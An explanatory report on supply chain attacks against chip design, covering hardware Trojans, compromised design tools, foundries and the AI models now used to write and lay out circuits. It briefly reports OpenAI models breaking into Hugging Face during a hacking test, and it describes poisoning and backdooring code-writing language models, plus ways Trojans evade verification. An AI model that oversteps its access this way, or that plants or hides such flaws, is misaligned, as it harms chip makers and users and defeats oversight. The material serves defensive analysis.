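# Supply chain attacks on chip design and the protection of the AI used in it

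## How a chip is designed and where AI is used

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that can hold billions of transistors, tiny switches that combine into logic gates. Few companies make a chip alone. The firm that sells it usually writes part of the design itself, rents the design software, licenses circuit blocks (called third-party IP) from other firms and sends the finished layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. A supply chain attack on chip design targets one of those outside contributors, or the files that pass between them, to introduce a flaw into the finished chip. AI models are now another outside contributor, with weaknesses of their own.

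Chip design programs are called electronic design automation (EDA) tools, or CAD tools in older papers. Three companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, dominate the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026).

### One adder, from specification to silicon

*LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026) describes chip design as a series of stages that refine a description in ordinary language into precise hardware. The hard part is keeping the meaning intact from one stage to the next.

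An adder, a circuit that sums two binary numbers, is simple enough to follow through the whole design process. It starts with a specification, a document that requires the circuit to add two 32-bit numbers within one clock cycle, at a stated clock speed and within a power limit. An engineer then writes register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in the language Verilog, to describe what the circuit does in each clock cycle. The main part of an adder's code is a single line, sum = a + b, which doesn't specify which logic gates to use.

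Simulation comes next. A verification engineer writes a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a software model of the circuit and compares the outputs with the right answers. Engineers can't try every input. Two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, about 18 billion billion, and testing them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. Engineers instead test typical values, random values and edge cases, such as adding one to the largest number, and track how much of the design the tests have exercised. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts verification at more than 60% of the design cycle.

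Logic synthesis software then turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. It needs two more files: timing constraints, which set the clock speed the circuit must reach, and a cell library, a catalogue of ready-drawn gates with the size, delay and power of each. At bit position i, with input bits aᵢ and bᵢ and a carry cᵢ from the position to the right, the gates must produce

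sᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ ⊕ cᵢ

cᵢ₊₁ = (aᵢ AND bᵢ) OR (cᵢ AND (aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ))

where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The simplest netlist chains 32 copies of this pair, and the last bit has to wait while a carry ripples through all the others. A faster netlist works out the carries in parallel, in a tree about five levels deep (the base-2 logarithm of 32), and spends more gates on it. The software picks a structure to suit the clock. The two netlists look nothing alike and add identically, so reading a netlist by eye is close to useless as a check.

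Placement software gives every cell a position on the chip, and routing software draws the metal wires between them. Both follow the foundry's process design kit, a package of rules and device models for one manufacturing process. The output is the layout, a very large file of geometric shapes, usually in a format called GDSII. Designers may add licensed blocks at this stage as finished layout, or earlier as RTL or a netlist.

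The last set of checks the design team runs on the layout is called sign-off. Static timing analysis adds up the delays along each path to confirm that every signal arrives before the next clock tick. Signal integrity analysis looks for wires that disturb the signals in neighbouring wires. Other tools check the layout's shapes against the foundry's rules and confirm that the layout matches the netlist. The company then sends the layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out, and the design is fixed. The foundry makes masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer, and processes the silicon. A test machine then applies input patterns to each chip and discards chips that produce wrong outputs. The patterns are designed to detect manufacturing defects such as broken wires.

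| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who supplies tools and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Product requirements | Written specification | Mostly the chip company itself |
| RTL design | Specification, licensed blocks | RTL | IP vendors; increasingly, AI vendors |
| Simulation | RTL, testbench | Pass or fail reports, coverage figures | EDA vendors (Cadence's Xcelium, Siemens's Questa) |
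| Logic synthesis | RTL, timing constraints, cell library | Netlist | EDA vendors; the foundry or a library vendor |
| Placement and routing | Netlist, cell outlines, process design kit | Layout | EDA vendors (Synopsys's Fusion Compiler); the foundry |
| Sign-off | Layout, netlist, RTL, foundry rules | Reports that clear the design for tape-out | EDA vendors (Siemens's Calibre); the foundry |
| Manufacture | Layout | Masks, then wafers of chips | The foundry and its mask maker |
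| Test | Chips, test patterns | Working chips, rejects | Test-equipment makers and test contractors |

### Hardware Trojans and the equivalence check

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that stays hidden until a rare condition sets it off. The condition is called the trigger, and the resulting harm is called the payload. In the adder, the trigger might be one particular pair of numbers and the payload a wrong sum. In a cryptographic block, the payload might be a leaked key. Anyone who can alter the RTL, the netlist, the layout or a licensed block could in principle insert a Trojan. With 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, a simulation has almost no chance of hitting a well-chosen trigger.

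Unlike simulation, an equivalence check tests mathematically whether two descriptions of a circuit, such as the RTL and the netlist, behave identically. The tool builds a logical formula that is true only for inputs that make the two outputs differ, then searches for such an input. If it proves that none exists, the result covers all 2⁶⁴ cases. The check would therefore reveal a Trojan added during synthesis as a mismatch, but it would miss one already in the RTL because both descriptions would contain it.

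### Four uses of AI

Engineers use AI in chip design in four ways, which differ in how much each can change the circuit.

Predictive models estimate how good a finished layout will be. Engineers judge a layout by its power, performance (speed) and area (PPA), and the reliable way to learn these is to finish the layout and measure them. This is slow, and Rob Knoth of Cadence told Tom's Hardware that a single tool call at this stage can take "hours to days". A model trained on past layouts can look at an early placement and forecast, for instance, where too many wires will need the same space. Zang and colleagues date this generation of models to 2018–2023 and note that the models give advice but have no authority to act on it. A wrong forecast may still lead a team to discard a good layout or pursue a bad one.

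Optimisers go further and search for better layouts. Synopsys launched DSO.ai in March 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (2026). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries options, receives a score and shifts towards what scored well; here the score is PPA. Optimisation is the most established of the four uses. DSO.ai has passed 100 production tape-outs, and AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement learning system for placing large blocks, has contributed to chips that went to manufacture. An optimiser changes how a circuit is laid out on the silicon but should not change what the circuit computes.

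Language models that write RTL determine what the circuit computes. They write either Verilog or C++ that a high-level synthesis tool converts into Verilog. Early results were modest. Zang and colleagues cite a pass rate of about 63% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on VerilogEval, a set of small coding exercises. They compare relying on such exercises to judging an aircraft engineer by paper planes. Xu and colleagues describe VRank, which has a model write many versions of a circuit, simulates them all on the same testbench, groups those with matching outputs and favours the largest group. VRank raised correctness on the same exercises by 10.5%.

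In November 2026, OpenAI and AMD disclosed that OpenAI's models had rewritten RTL for AMD's next flagship graphics chip and improved PPA by up to 14%, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. OpenAI estimated that the work, which took under five months, would have taken a year with conventional engineering.

Finally, agents run the tools. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly plans, starts a simulation or layout run, reads the report and makes changes. Cadence announced its ChipStack AI Super Agent on 10 February 2026, built on a startup it had bought the previous November, and named Altera, Nvidia and Qualcomm among the early users. The agent translates an engineer's request into the right sequence of operations in the existing tools but does not replace the timing or verification engines, according to Tom's Hardware's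 *Cadence embeds AI 'super agent' to assist engineers when designing EDA tools*. Siemens followed the same month with agents that check RTL and work with general coding assistants such as Claude Code.

On 28 September 2026, Synopsys launched AgentEngineer, a set of seven agents that includes one for verification and one that takes a design from floorplan through sign-off. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* reports more than 50 customer engagements and a plan for general availability by the end of 2026. Two days later, Synopsys and OpenAI agreed to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to operate Synopsys's tools. It will run on OpenAI-hosted computers, so customers' confidential designs will be sent there. The companies promise encryption and no training on customer data, but had not published hosting regions or default retention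 periods when they announced the deal.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how good these agents are. Synopsys advertises validated RTL up to 50 times faster than with its own older workflow. Fujitsu, a customer, reported a much smaller productivity gain of 10% to 30%, though for a different task, writing RTL. Cadence and Synopsys both claim level 5, the highest, on autonomy scales they drew up themselves, but Synopsys leaves crucial approvals to human engineers. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that the company was still "a long way" from having AI design a new graphics chip end to end.

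In all of these products, the model generates proposals, and a conventional tool, which gives the same answer every time, does the calculation and the checking. Zang and colleagues base their case for agents on this arrangement. They argue that a model's guesses are acceptable as long as none reaches the foundry without passing the compiler, the timing analysis and the design rules. This argument holds for accidental errors of the kinds those tools measure, but a deliberate flaw may be legal Verilog that meets timing and breaks no rule.

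Someone could plant such a flaw through the model. Data poisoning means planting bad examples in a model's training data, such as Verilog files in a public code collection. A model backdoor, which poisoning can create, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen cue, such as a word or phrase in a request for code or a shape in a layout. Research papers call this cue a trigger too, but it acts on the AI model while engineers are designing the chip, whereas a hardware Trojan's trigger acts on the finished chip, perhaps years later. A single attack can involve both if the cue makes a backdoored language model write RTL that contains a Trojan. Selection by majority, as in VRank, offers little protection because it depends on mistakes differing between versions, and a backdoored model could put the same flaw into most versions.

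### Jalapeño, and the price of a late mistake

Jalapeño, an inference accelerator (a chip that runs trained AI models), is the best-documented case of AI being used across a whole commercial design. OpenAI (2026) unveiled it with the chip company Broadcom on 24 June 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), OpenAI's team averaged fewer than 100 people and Broadcom handled mainly physical design and manufacture. Engineers described parts of the chip in a higher-level language, and XLS, an open-source tool that began at Google, converted those descriptions into Verilog. The engineers also used OpenAI's models to analyse, change or generate pieces of the design, then checked the results.

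OpenAI credits AI with shorter design and verification loops and better arithmetic circuits in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It reports that some matrix-multiplication units were 10% smaller than a version optimised by human engineers. In a post on 18 November, OpenAI added that its models had optimised circuits used in the Jalapeño chip and improved designs for RISC-V cores, which are processors built on an open instruction set.

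The headline figure of nine months covers the time from the first RTL to tape-out. The project took just under 20 months from initial architecture to first chip. In Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, compared the nine months with an older norm of 18 months to two years. He also said that the team had used the standard EDA flow for sign-off because "there's no real alternative today". Ho says the design began without a line of existing code, but it still depended on an open-source converter, OpenAI's own models, commercial sign-off tools, Broadcom and a foundry.

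OpenAI has already revised its chip, and the second version, B0, reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first, A0. Mistakes in hardware are serious because revisions like this are slow and expensive. A software company can fix a bug by changing the code and distributing copies at almost no cost, but a chip company has to correct the design, repeat the checks, pay for new masks (a set costs millions of dollars on an advanced process) and wait months for the foundry. Even before tape-out, a mistake costs more to fix at each later stage. Xu and colleagues point out that an ambiguity in the specification shows up later only as a low-level symptom, which engineers struggle to trace back to its source.

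Flaws are even harder to fix once the chips are in customers' machines. Firmware can sometimes avoid using a faulty block, which usually slows the chip, but it cannot change the gates. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because a lookup table lacked a few entries. Intel offered free replacements and took a charge of $475 million. That flaw was accidental, and users could reproduce it once they knew which numbers to divide. A Trojan is harder to detect because the chip works normally until the trigger arrives, so the company keeps shipping it.

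## Where an attacker can enter, and what has happened so far

To plant a Trojan, an attacker must be able to change the design at some point between the specification and the packaged chip. *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (Areno, 2020), a white paper for Intel, splits a component's life into seven stages and matches 19 kinds of attack to them. These range from attacks by a dishonest employee, which are a risk at every stage, to a dealer's resale of chips taken from a recycling stream. The paper does not cover AI tools, and it covers licensed blocks and the foundry only briefly. With those added, an attacker has six main ways in.

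| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | What they could change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | A job or a stolen login at the chip company | RTL, netlist, layout, tests | Colleagues who review changes |
| Licensed blocks | A position at the vendor, or control of the delivery | Anything inside the block | The vendor; the customer only in part |
| Design software | Control of a tool, plug-in or update | Every design the tool processes | A team that checks the result with an unrelated tool |
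| AI models and their data | Influence over training data, model files or the model's inputs | Generated RTL, forecasts, an agent's commands | Engineers who review the output; the model's developer |
| Foundry | The layout, and a say in how the masks are made | Transistors and wires | A laboratory that dissects finished chips |
| Packaging and test | The physical chips, test programs or keys | Test results, keys, settings, whole parts | The chip company, if it retests samples |

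### Insiders

A design engineer already has permission to edit the RTL and knows which parts of the circuit the testbench barely tests. Version control records who changed each line, and a colleague usually reviews the change, so an insider would want a Trojan that looks like a clumsy optimisation or forgotten debugging code. Areno describes another route, in which a supplier suggests a change that looks harmless but later lets someone push the system into an undefined state. A verification engineer could do as much harm without touching the circuit, by deleting the only test that would expose a flaw.

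An outsider who steals an employee's login gets that employee's permissions but not their knowledge. A closed network would keep out most such outsiders, but design teams increasingly rely on services that need an outside connection, including the OpenAI-hosted computers that will run GPT-Synopsys.

### Licensed blocks

A large chip may combine dozens of licensed blocks, such as processor cores, memory controllers and USB interfaces. An attacker at the vendor can add any behaviour to one of them, and the customer has no clean copy to compare it with. Simulation against the vendor's documentation tests what the block should do, so it rarely uncovers extra behaviour that occurs only in one unusual case.

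Often the customer can't read the code, because vendors encrypt their RTL to protect trade secrets. The customer's EDA tools decrypt it internally, so engineers can simulate and synthesise the block without seeing its contents. Animesh Chhotaray and colleagues examined the industry standard for this encryption in *Standardizing Bad Cryptographic Practice* (2017) and found mistakes that let them recover a block's entire source. They could also insert a Trojan into an encrypted block and produce a file that still complied with the standard, so an attacker need not work for the vendor. Their example was a circuit for AES, a widely used encryption algorithm, that worked correctly on every input except one, for which it output the secret key. An AES input has 128 bits, so simulation has practically no chance of finding that one.

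The damage a malicious block can do depends on what it can reach. A USB controller with direct access to main memory could copy data that belongs to other parts of the chip, while a video decoder confined to its own region of memory could do much less. A malicious processor core could do the most damage. In 2008 Samuel King and colleagues at the University of Illinois added 1,341 gates to a processor so that an attacker could log in to the machine and take full control of it.

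Vendors have strong reasons not to do this deliberately. They sell the same block to many customers, any of whom might find the Trojan, and few would stay in business if one did. A corrupt employee, an intruder or a government that can put pressure on the vendor is a more plausible culprit. Reuse makes a bad block harder to remove. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Becomes Much Bigger Issue For AI/ML Chips, Tools*, Raj Jammy of MITRE Engenuity, a non-profit technology foundation, points out that companies often reuse blocks and asks whether they have kept track of versions and fixes. A company that hasn't may be unable to tell which of its chips contain the bad block.

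### Design software

Areno warns that a corrupted design tool could add a Trojan to the circuits it processes or quietly send design files to an outside server. Plug-ins, the add-on modules that hardware vendors supply for these tools, are an easier target because many carry no digital signature and an attacker on the network could swap one during download. The real cases Areno lists under design tools involve malware for AutoCAD, a general drafting program, and were aimed at espionage.

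### AI models and their data

An attacker can influence a model without entering the chip company. Language models learn from public code, much of it written by strangers, and a design team may use a model from a firm it has never dealt with. Under the multi-year partnership that Synopsys (2026) announced, users of GPT-Synopsys will depend on OpenAI's training data, staff and computers as well as Synopsys's. Teams that run their own models often download them from public repositories. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into one of the biggest, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking abilities, according to Claims Journal's *Analog Devices Assessing Latest Cyber Breach Claim From Hackers* (2026). An intruder who could also change files there could reach every team that downloads them.

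Semiconductor Engineering published a list of five threats to AI in chip design, which it credits to a group of white-hat hackers, who look for weaknesses so that owners can fix them. Three of the threats could alter a design: adversarial inputs, data poisoning and supply chain attacks. Attackers build adversarial inputs to make a model err, a technique that dates back to attempts to evade email spam filters in the early 2000s. In chip design, such an input might be a layout with a shape adjusted so that a model overlooks a defect. Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data, and the damage can spread if engineers use the poisoned model to train others. In a supply chain attack, someone maliciously changes the model itself at its source, during a download or in an update.

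The other two threats are forms of theft. The hackers describe model inversion as inferring a chip's architecture from a model's output. Researchers usually use the term for reconstructing training data, which for an EDA vendor would mean its customers' or its own past designs. Model extraction means obtaining a copy of the model, which an attacker could use to copy the chip or introduce weaknesses into it. Neither threat changes a circuit directly, but a private copy would be useful for testing adversarial inputs, because those that fool the copy often fool the original too.

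The hackers suggested using several models trained on different data, so that a manipulated model's output would differ from the others'. Like VRank's majority vote, this fails if the models share a flaw, as they might if they were all trained on the same public Verilog. The hackers also suggested making models explain their decisions, which they thought would make it harder to infer a design from the output. This seems more likely to make it easier, since an explanation gives an attacker more output to study, although it might help an engineer spot manipulation. They also recommended thorough testing.

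Their boldest claim was that secure hardware and software can "prevent attackers from manipulating the AI algorithms" used in chip design. Semiconductor Engineering offers no supporting experiment and does not define "secure." Whether such protection works probably depends on the attack. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a model file since its maker signed it, which would stop a swap during download, but it can't show that the training data were clean before then. An adversarial input can also arrive in a file the model is supposed to read, without anyone breaking into the computer.

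Mike Borza, a scientist at Synopsys, was more cautious in the same article, saying that nobody could promise to stop corruption completely but that there was a high probability of detecting it. He was confident because Synopsys trained its tools on private, tightly controlled collections of past designs, at a time when most AI in EDA was reinforcement learning. Language models that write RTL learn from a much wider and less controlled range of material, so they lack this protection.

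### The foundry

The foundry makes legitimate changes to the layout it receives. For example, mask makers distort shapes slightly so that they print correctly, and foundries may add dummy pieces of metal to keep each layer flat. The masks therefore never match the customer's file exactly, and a malicious change would be one among thousands of legitimate ones.

To add a useful Trojan, someone at the foundry would first have to work out what the shapes in the layout do, which is laborious but feasible. Most of the layout consists of standard cells from a library that the foundry knows or supplied, so software can recognise each gate by its shape and follow the wires to rebuild a netlist. This netlist has no meaningful names, so the attacker has to find the registers that hold, for example, an encryption key, but can identify them from the regular structure of a published algorithm such as AES.

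An attacker also needs space on the chip. Placement software leaves gaps between working cells because the wires need room, and it fills them with filler cells that compute nothing. An attacker can replace some fillers with working gates and run new wires through the unused parts of the metal layers. The additions have to be small, since heavy new loads on existing wires would slow the circuit enough to show up in timing tests.

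Tiago Perez and Samuel Pagliarini tested this attack on real silicon in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*. They used the engineering change order, an ordinary function of layout software that lets engineers patch a nearly finished design while leaving the rest in place. Their test chip, made in an older 65-nanometre process, held four encryption circuits, and they inserted a side-channel Trojan into each. This kind of Trojan leaks information through a physical property of the chip rather than through its outputs. Theirs varied the chip's power consumption according to the secret key, so someone measuring the power supply could recover the key. The attack took a little over an hour to mount and worked on every sample they tested.

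Equivalence checks and sign-off could not have caught the change because they happen before the layout leaves the design team. Factory tests would also struggle to catch it, because the chip's outputs were correct. But a spy would need physical access to the chip to measure its power, so this Trojan is more of a threat to payment cards or captured military equipment than to a server in a locked data centre. The researchers also didn't have to hide their work from colleagues at a commercial foundry.

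Attackers don't always need physical access. In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a processor with a Trojan that a remote attacker could trigger by running software on the machine. The trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores charge, and it takes up almost no space. A particular, unusual pattern of circuit activity fills it a little at a time, and it drains during normal activity. Once it is full, it flips a bit that gives an ordinary program full control of the processor.

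A lone foundry worker would find this difficult, because someone has to alter the mask data and get the change past the people who prepare and inspect the masks. A small group with the right access, or a foundry acting under government orders, is a more likely attacker. The customer could discover the change by dissecting sample chips and comparing images of them with the layout, but this is slow and expensive. A foundry could also leave the design unaltered and, as Areno notes, secretly make more chips than the customer ordered, then sell the extras to someone who wants to tamper with them.

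### Packaging and test

After manufacture, contractors cut up the wafers, put each chip in a package, test it and load any secret keys. To make testing possible, design software links the storage elements of virtually every digital chip into a scan chain, which lets a test machine load and read the chip's internal state. Borza compared adding a scan chain to injecting a Trojan, since both add circuitry that isn't in the chip's functional specification. Manufacturers usually lock such features by blowing electrical fuses, and Areno warns that an attacker who tampers with the fuses could leave sensitive functions open in chips that customers receive.

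Someone at this stage could also load weak keys, falsify test results to hide an earlier change, or replace a genuine chip with a lookalike. A lookalike may draw a different amount of power from the original, but a contractor who checks parts only by eye won't notice. Weak keys are harder to spot because the chip itself is sound. Areno's example is a 2017 flaw in security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, in which an accidental error in the code that generated the keys undermined the chips' security without any change to their transistors.

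### Thefts and claims of theft

Between March and June 2025, three groups of hackers working for the Chinese state targeted Taiwan's chip industry, as the security company Proofpoint reported in *Phish and Chips*. One group posed as a graduate student looking for work. It wrote to recruiters from hijacked accounts at Taiwanese universities and attached files that installed remote-control malware. Another sent fake login warnings to collect passwords, and the third approached financial analysts who cover the industry. Proofpoint judged the motive "most likely espionage" in all three campaigns.

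The company estimated that the hackers had targeted 15 to 20 organisations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks target Taiwan semiconductor industry*. Reuters could not establish whether any of the attacks succeeded. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, said attackers often start with smaller suppliers, which have weaker defences. It cited a June 2025 phishing campaign against a chemical company that serves the chip industry.

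In an earlier intrusion, a group called Chimera spent more than two years undetected in the network of NXP, Europe's largest chipmaker, and stole chip designs. The intrusion came to light in late 2023.

The clearest case from 2026 is the intrusion at Analog Devices, an American chip designer and manufacturer, which discovered it on 23 June. The company confirmed in a filing to the US securities regulator, Analog Devices' *Form 8-K* (2026), that the intruders had taken files. It did not say which files, so it is not publicly known whether they included designs. A gang called ExfilSquad claimed to have stolen data on the company's customers, and Analog Devices was still assessing that claim at the end of July.

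Other claims from 2026 are weaker. In July a new gang, D1R, claimed to have reached a 40,000-entry database through a flaw in Synopsys's website and then to have attacked Bosch, a Synopsys customer. Synopsys investigated and found no evidence of a breach, and the gang's screenshot of supposed Bosch data seems to come from a public user manual, according to SC Media's *Synopsys denies data breach claims by new ransomware group D1R* (2026).

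Nvidia's case remains in dispute. A gang called The Gentlemen claimed in November 2026 to have stolen engineering documents, and on 3 December another gang, Inc Ransom, claimed to have taken 650 gigabytes, as TechRadar reported in *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026). Nvidia said after the first claim that it had found "no indication" of any effect on its systems. Inc Ransom may be reselling The Gentlemen's archive. A researcher examining Inc Ransom's screenshots for Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* saw parts lists, manufacturing information and references to Ingrasys, an Nvidia supplier. These relate more to the equipment built around a chip than to the circuit inside it.

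Foundries and assemblers have had breaches too. TSMC, the largest foundry, confirmed in November 2026 that employee records had leaked from a cloud provider but said the leak did not involve customer data, according to TechRadar's *TSMC confirms cyberattack and data breach* (2026). Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, confirmed a hack in 2024. A broadcaster verified some of the documents the hackers had published, according to NL Times' *Nijmegen chipmaker hit by ransomware attack; Hackers threatening to leak trade secrets* (2024). Bram Nauta, a professor of chip design, thought the valuable secrets lay in Nexperia's production process rather than in its chips.

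### Alleged sabotage

Hackers have sabotaged software and firmware on a large scale. In one of Areno's examples, attackers hijacked ASUS's software updates and installed malware on thousands of computers. His two examples of malicious hardware, King's laboratory processor and a 2018 Bloomberg report, are much weaker.

Bloomberg reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg stood by the story, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The reported sabotage would have happened when a factory assembled the boards, not during chip design.

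A dispute in 2012 came closer to chip design. Two British researchers, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods, announced that they had found a backdoor in a programmable chip with military uses, made by the American company Microsemi, and argued that it was deliberate. Microsemi replied that they had found an internal test facility and denied designing any feature to get around its customers' security. No one showed that an outsider had planted the feature, and an undocumented test feature can be hard to tell from a deliberate backdoor.

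None of these cases is a confirmed Trojan in a commercial chip design. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because a well-made Trojan stays hidden and a company that found one would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

### What a thief learns

Stolen files can make sabotage much easier. A foundry attacker who has only the layout must rebuild the netlist and guess which registers matter, whereas the RTL names the registers and often includes explanatory comments. Verification files may be even more useful, because coverage reports list the conditions that simulation never reached, and a trigger that relies on one of those conditions is more likely to go undetected in testing. Stolen code also shows how a company's engineers name things and write comments, which could help an attacker backdoor an AI model so that it responds to text the engineers are likely to type.

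Stolen design files stay useful for a long time. A company can reset its passwords after a breach, but PYMNTS's *Supply Chain Cyberattack Puts Enterprise Trade Secrets at Risk* points out that a leaked schematic doesn't expire. The article covers a gang's December 2025 claim that it stole circuit board layouts and other engineering files from Luxshare, a Chinese company that assembles products for Apple. Neither Apple nor Luxshare had confirmed the attack when MacRumors' *Apple's Secret Product Plans Stolen in Luxshare Cyberattack* (2026) warned that detailed knowledge of a device's layout could help someone attack its hardware or firmware. Chip companies reuse blocks from one generation to the next, so files stolen today may describe parts of a chip that hasn't yet reached tape-out.

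Copying a design file requires only permission to read it, so a thief still needs a way to change the design. Some intrusions may provide both kinds of access. An engineer's account can usually edit the files it can open, and the group inside NXP had more than two years to study the company's network, although the reports describe only theft.

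## Tampered design software

Engineers can't judge a netlist or layout by eye, so an attacker who controls a design tool can change a circuit without an account at the chip company. The change will reach the factory unless a later check compares the tool's output with something the tool didn't produce.

### Thompson's compiler

In *Circuit CAD Tools as a Security Threat* (2008), Roy, Koushanfar and Markov described how an attacker could plant a Trojan during design by altering either the design tool itself or the short scripts that a design team uses to load files, set options and start each step. A script can edit the RTL just before synthesis or the netlist just after it, so this second method works even with a commercial tool whose code the attacker has never seen. Editing the RTL is easier because it is ordinary text, and synthesis then mixes the Trojan's gates in with the rest.

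Neither route requires the attacker to know the design in advance. Like an attacker at the foundry, a script can recognise an encryption circuit by its published constants and fixed wiring. It can recognise random number generators in a similar way, and small changes can ruin them. According to Roy and colleagues, changing one digit of a constant in a common type of generator can make its sequence repeat ten times sooner. Many chips use random numbers to protect against attacks that measure power consumption, so a weak generator would make those attacks possible again.

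The Trojan also has to stay inactive during testing. The paper suggests a hidden counter that keeps it from activating for the first few hours or weeks of operation. At a clock speed of one gigahertz, an hour is 3.6 trillion cycles. A simulator running 1,000 cycles a second would take more than a century to simulate that hour.

Roy and colleagues cite "Reflections on Trusting Trust", a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson discussed compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. An attacker could alter a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would find the alteration, so the attacker would add a second one that makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. After compiling the altered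 source once, the attacker would restore the original. The source code would then be clean, but the working compiler would still add the password, as would every later compiler built with it.

A synthesis tool does for RTL roughly what a compiler does for software, and it is itself a compiled program. Reading an open-source tool's code therefore can't prove that the copy on a company's computers is free of tampering, although signed and reproducible builds can help. Roy and colleagues worried that open source might even help an attacker, who can alter the public code and replace the copy in use at one site with the altered version. A similar attack hit ordinary software in 2015, when developers who had downloaded an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, unknowingly put malware into their iPhone apps.

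Chip designers have one advantage over Thompson's programmers. Unlike most software teams, they routinely run an equivalence check on the synthesis tool's output.

The 2008 paper is two pages long and reports no measurements. Its main defence is a small extra circuit that monitors something simple, such as whether the chip's random numbers still look random, and shuts the chip down if they don't. The chip's designers would have to build that circuit with different tools. Roy and colleagues conceded that this might slow a resourceful attacker but wouldn't stop one.

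### Which check catches which tool

*CAD-Base* (Basu, Saeed and colleagues, 2019) examines what a corrupted tool could do at each of seven stages of the design process. It considers two culprits. An EDA vendor that also sells circuit blocks might sabotage a customer that competes with it, or a government might force a vendor to ship a malicious tool. The paper leaves out an outsider who alters the tools with malware, which seems at least as likely, since a vendor caught sabotaging customers would lose its business.

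The researchers modified open-source tools where they could. For commercial tools, whose source code they didn't have, they imitated the corruption with scripts or falsified input files. They then rated the impact of each attack by judgement rather than measurement, based largely on whether a normal commercial process would catch it and whether the attacker would need an accomplice.

| Tool | What a corrupted version does | Later check that catches it | Impact rating in *CAD-Base* |
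|---|---|---|---|
| High-level synthesis | Adds a Trojan as it writes the RTL | None in routine use in 2019 | High |
| Formal verification | Searches fewer clock cycles than asked | None | High |
| Logic synthesis | Adds hidden states or shortcuts to control circuits | Equivalence check | Low |
| Placement and routing | Weakens wiring, or adds a Trojan to the layout | None, if the tool writes a clean netlist for the checks | Medium for weak wiring, high for a Trojan |
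| Timing analysis | Uses false gate delays | None | Medium |
| Validation of first chips | Chooses poor signals to record | None | Low |
| Test-pattern generation | Leaves some faults untested | None | Low |

When a high-level synthesis tool turns C code into RTL, it decides which operation happens in which clock cycle, and its schedule shows when each adder and multiplier is idle. A corrupted tool can use the idle units to compute a false result, then substitute it for the true one when a trigger arrives. Basu and colleagues altered Bambu, an open-source tool, to add backdoors of this kind to standard benchmark programs. The circuits worked normally until they received a preset sequence of inputs, then gave plausible wrong answers. The backdoors increased circuit area by less than 5% on average and 13% at most, excluding on-chip memory.

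The researchers' second attack at this stage weakened AES-192, a version of AES that scrambles its data in 12 rounds. Their altered tool built a circuit whose round counter, once triggered, went up in twos, so the chip performed only six rounds. The change increased the circuit's area by less than 2%. Basu and colleagues note that cryptographers can recover the key if the circuit performs eight rounds or fewer. The published attack on eight rounds needs far more computation than anyone has available, but attacks on six rounds are practical.

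An equivalence check misses these Trojans, as it does any already in the RTL. Comparing the RTL with the original C would be more useful, but the researchers called that an open problem. Commercial tools now make that comparison, and some companies rely on them for sign-off. In *Who checks the checkers?* (2024), Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three of the major ones. They generated small random programs that each compute a fixed number, then used the checkers to compare each program with a circuit that outputs that number. They found 16 bugs, of which the vendors confirmed 12. Nine of the 16 caused a checker to report two different designs as equivalent.

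Those bugs were accidental, and an attacker would have to design a Trojan around one of them. *CAD-Base*'s high rating for this stage now applies mainly to teams that skip the comparison. The stage matters to AI hardware because OpenAI used such a converter, XLS, for parts of Jalapeño.

A corrupted verification tool can let a flaw through without changing the circuit. Basu and colleagues looked at bounded model checkers, which take a rule, such as "this output never carries the secret key", and search every possible behaviour of the circuit for a set number of clock cycles. One of their test circuits, AES-T800, contains a Trojan that leaks part of the key after four particular inputs in a row, so a search must cover at least four cycles to find it. A corrupted checker could search three cycles when asked for five and report that the circuit obeys the rule.

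An engineer might notice that a shortened search finishes sooner. Searching AES-T800 took 27 seconds for four cycles and 19 for three, but cutting five cycles to four saved only a second. The researchers suggest planting a bug that appears only in the last cycle requested. If the tool reports that the design is clean, it has cut the search short. A tool that shortens the search only for certain rules would pass this test unless the planted bug breaks one of those rules. Even without tampering, a search can be too short. A five-cycle search missed two Trojans in a small processor, and Basu and colleagues estimate that finding them would take more than 100 cycles.

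Logic synthesis got a low rating. Many control circuits are state machines, which step through a fixed list of states such as idle, loading and encrypting. Two bits can represent four states, so a machine with three states leaves one code unused. A corrupted tool can turn the unused code into a hidden state, or add a shortcut that skips a required step. Either change shows up as a mismatch in the equivalence check.

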